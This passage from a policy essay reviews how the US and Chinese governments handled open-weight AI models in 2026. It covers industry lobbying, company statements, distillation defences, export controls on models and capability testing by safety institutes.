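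On 24 July more than 25 companies published a letter against restrictions. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. In the letter, hosted by Microsoft (2026), they argued that America's lead depends on a strong, open ecosystem that reaches every sector, and compared open weights with the open-source software that much of the US government relies on. They warned against "premature restrictions", a phrase that echoes the 2024 demand for evidence, but their case was mostly about competition. Many of them sell the chips, servers or services that people need to run open-weight models.

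Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed within days and Anthropic did not. Shortly before OpenAI signed, Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape" of "full AI communism" (quoted in Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). Ball had helped to draft the Action Plan. His comment doesn't establish that he or OpenAI had changed position, because he was posting on his own account and someone can support American open-weight models without wanting them to replace closed ones.

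Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in a separate statement, *Our position on open-weights models*, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the US and use it for conquest or repression. He points out that this danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights. It therefore falls outside marginal risk.

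Amodei thinks that open models may pose a higher misuse risk but that all powerful models need safety tests, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). This is close to what he said about R1 in 2025. Semafor also reports that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have been using mostly closed AI to plan attacks, which supports testing both open and closed models.

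#### What the government did instead

Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Zhou (2026) confirms in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. Zhou describes a narrower response of bans on government purchases, support for American open-weight models and technical defences by the American companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing conversation histories in ways that could extract Claude's reasoning.

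These defences are meant to protect a business, but they could also affect risk. If Chinese developers catch up partly by distilling American models, preventing distillation would lengthen their lag and give defenders more time. The effect may be small, as Lambert wrote in the April Interconnects post that distillation helps open-weight models keep pace on benchmarks somewhat, but not necessarily substantially. Zuckerberg defends distillation, arguing that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe.

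Congress was also thinking about competition. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A model's origin matters to users because of possible censorship or hidden weaknesses, but it matters much less to someone planning an attack, who would find an American open-weight model with the same abilities just as useful.

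That may be why Hedlin (2026) wrote in September, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, that the question of what to do about increasingly capable open-weight models had received "surprisingly little attention". Washington spent much of the summer arguing about Chinese models, but mostly about who should profit from them and who should be allowed to use them. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

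#### The strictest measures fell on closed models

Concern about misuse changed US policy in 2026, starting with closed models. Stanford HAI reported in August that the administration had moved away from "innovation first" and was requiring advance notice of new releases. The Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Officials were considering similar scrutiny of Chinese open models.

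Taking a closed model offline gives attackers who would have used it a reason to try an open-weight model. A government that restricts only closed models may therefore raise the marginal risk of open ones, as better safeguards on closed models do.

### China moves towards controls of its own

Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

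The exemption makes sense for models such as GLM-5.3, whose weights the government can no longer contain. But a new model's weights are not public until the developer releases them. If the final rules require even a simplified licence at that point, Chinese officials will be able to examine the model and perhaps stop its release, a power US officials lack over the same companies. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft.

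The ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim of the controls. They could also help China keep its best technology from a rival, and China proposed them while the United States was discussing measures against Chinese companies. The wording alone doesn't show which motive matters more, but the government's choice of which models to block will be better evidence. If it blocks a model that is unusually good at hacking but allows commercially valuable ones, preventing misuse will look like the main reason.

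### Did any government build the monitoring that NTIA wanted?

Governments have made partial progress since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute now estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, and CAISI has tested several Chinese models. The advance-notice requirement could add the early warning that NTIA hoped to get from closed models, if officials use the time to test those models.

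Measuring a model's capability is easier than deciding how to respond to it. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, with its planned release four days away, it completed the simulated company attack in one of ten attempts. An official would need to decide whether one success in ten justified a warning to hospitals, a request to Moonshot to wait, or no action. NTIA wanted thresholds set beforehand because four days is too little time to start deciding this.
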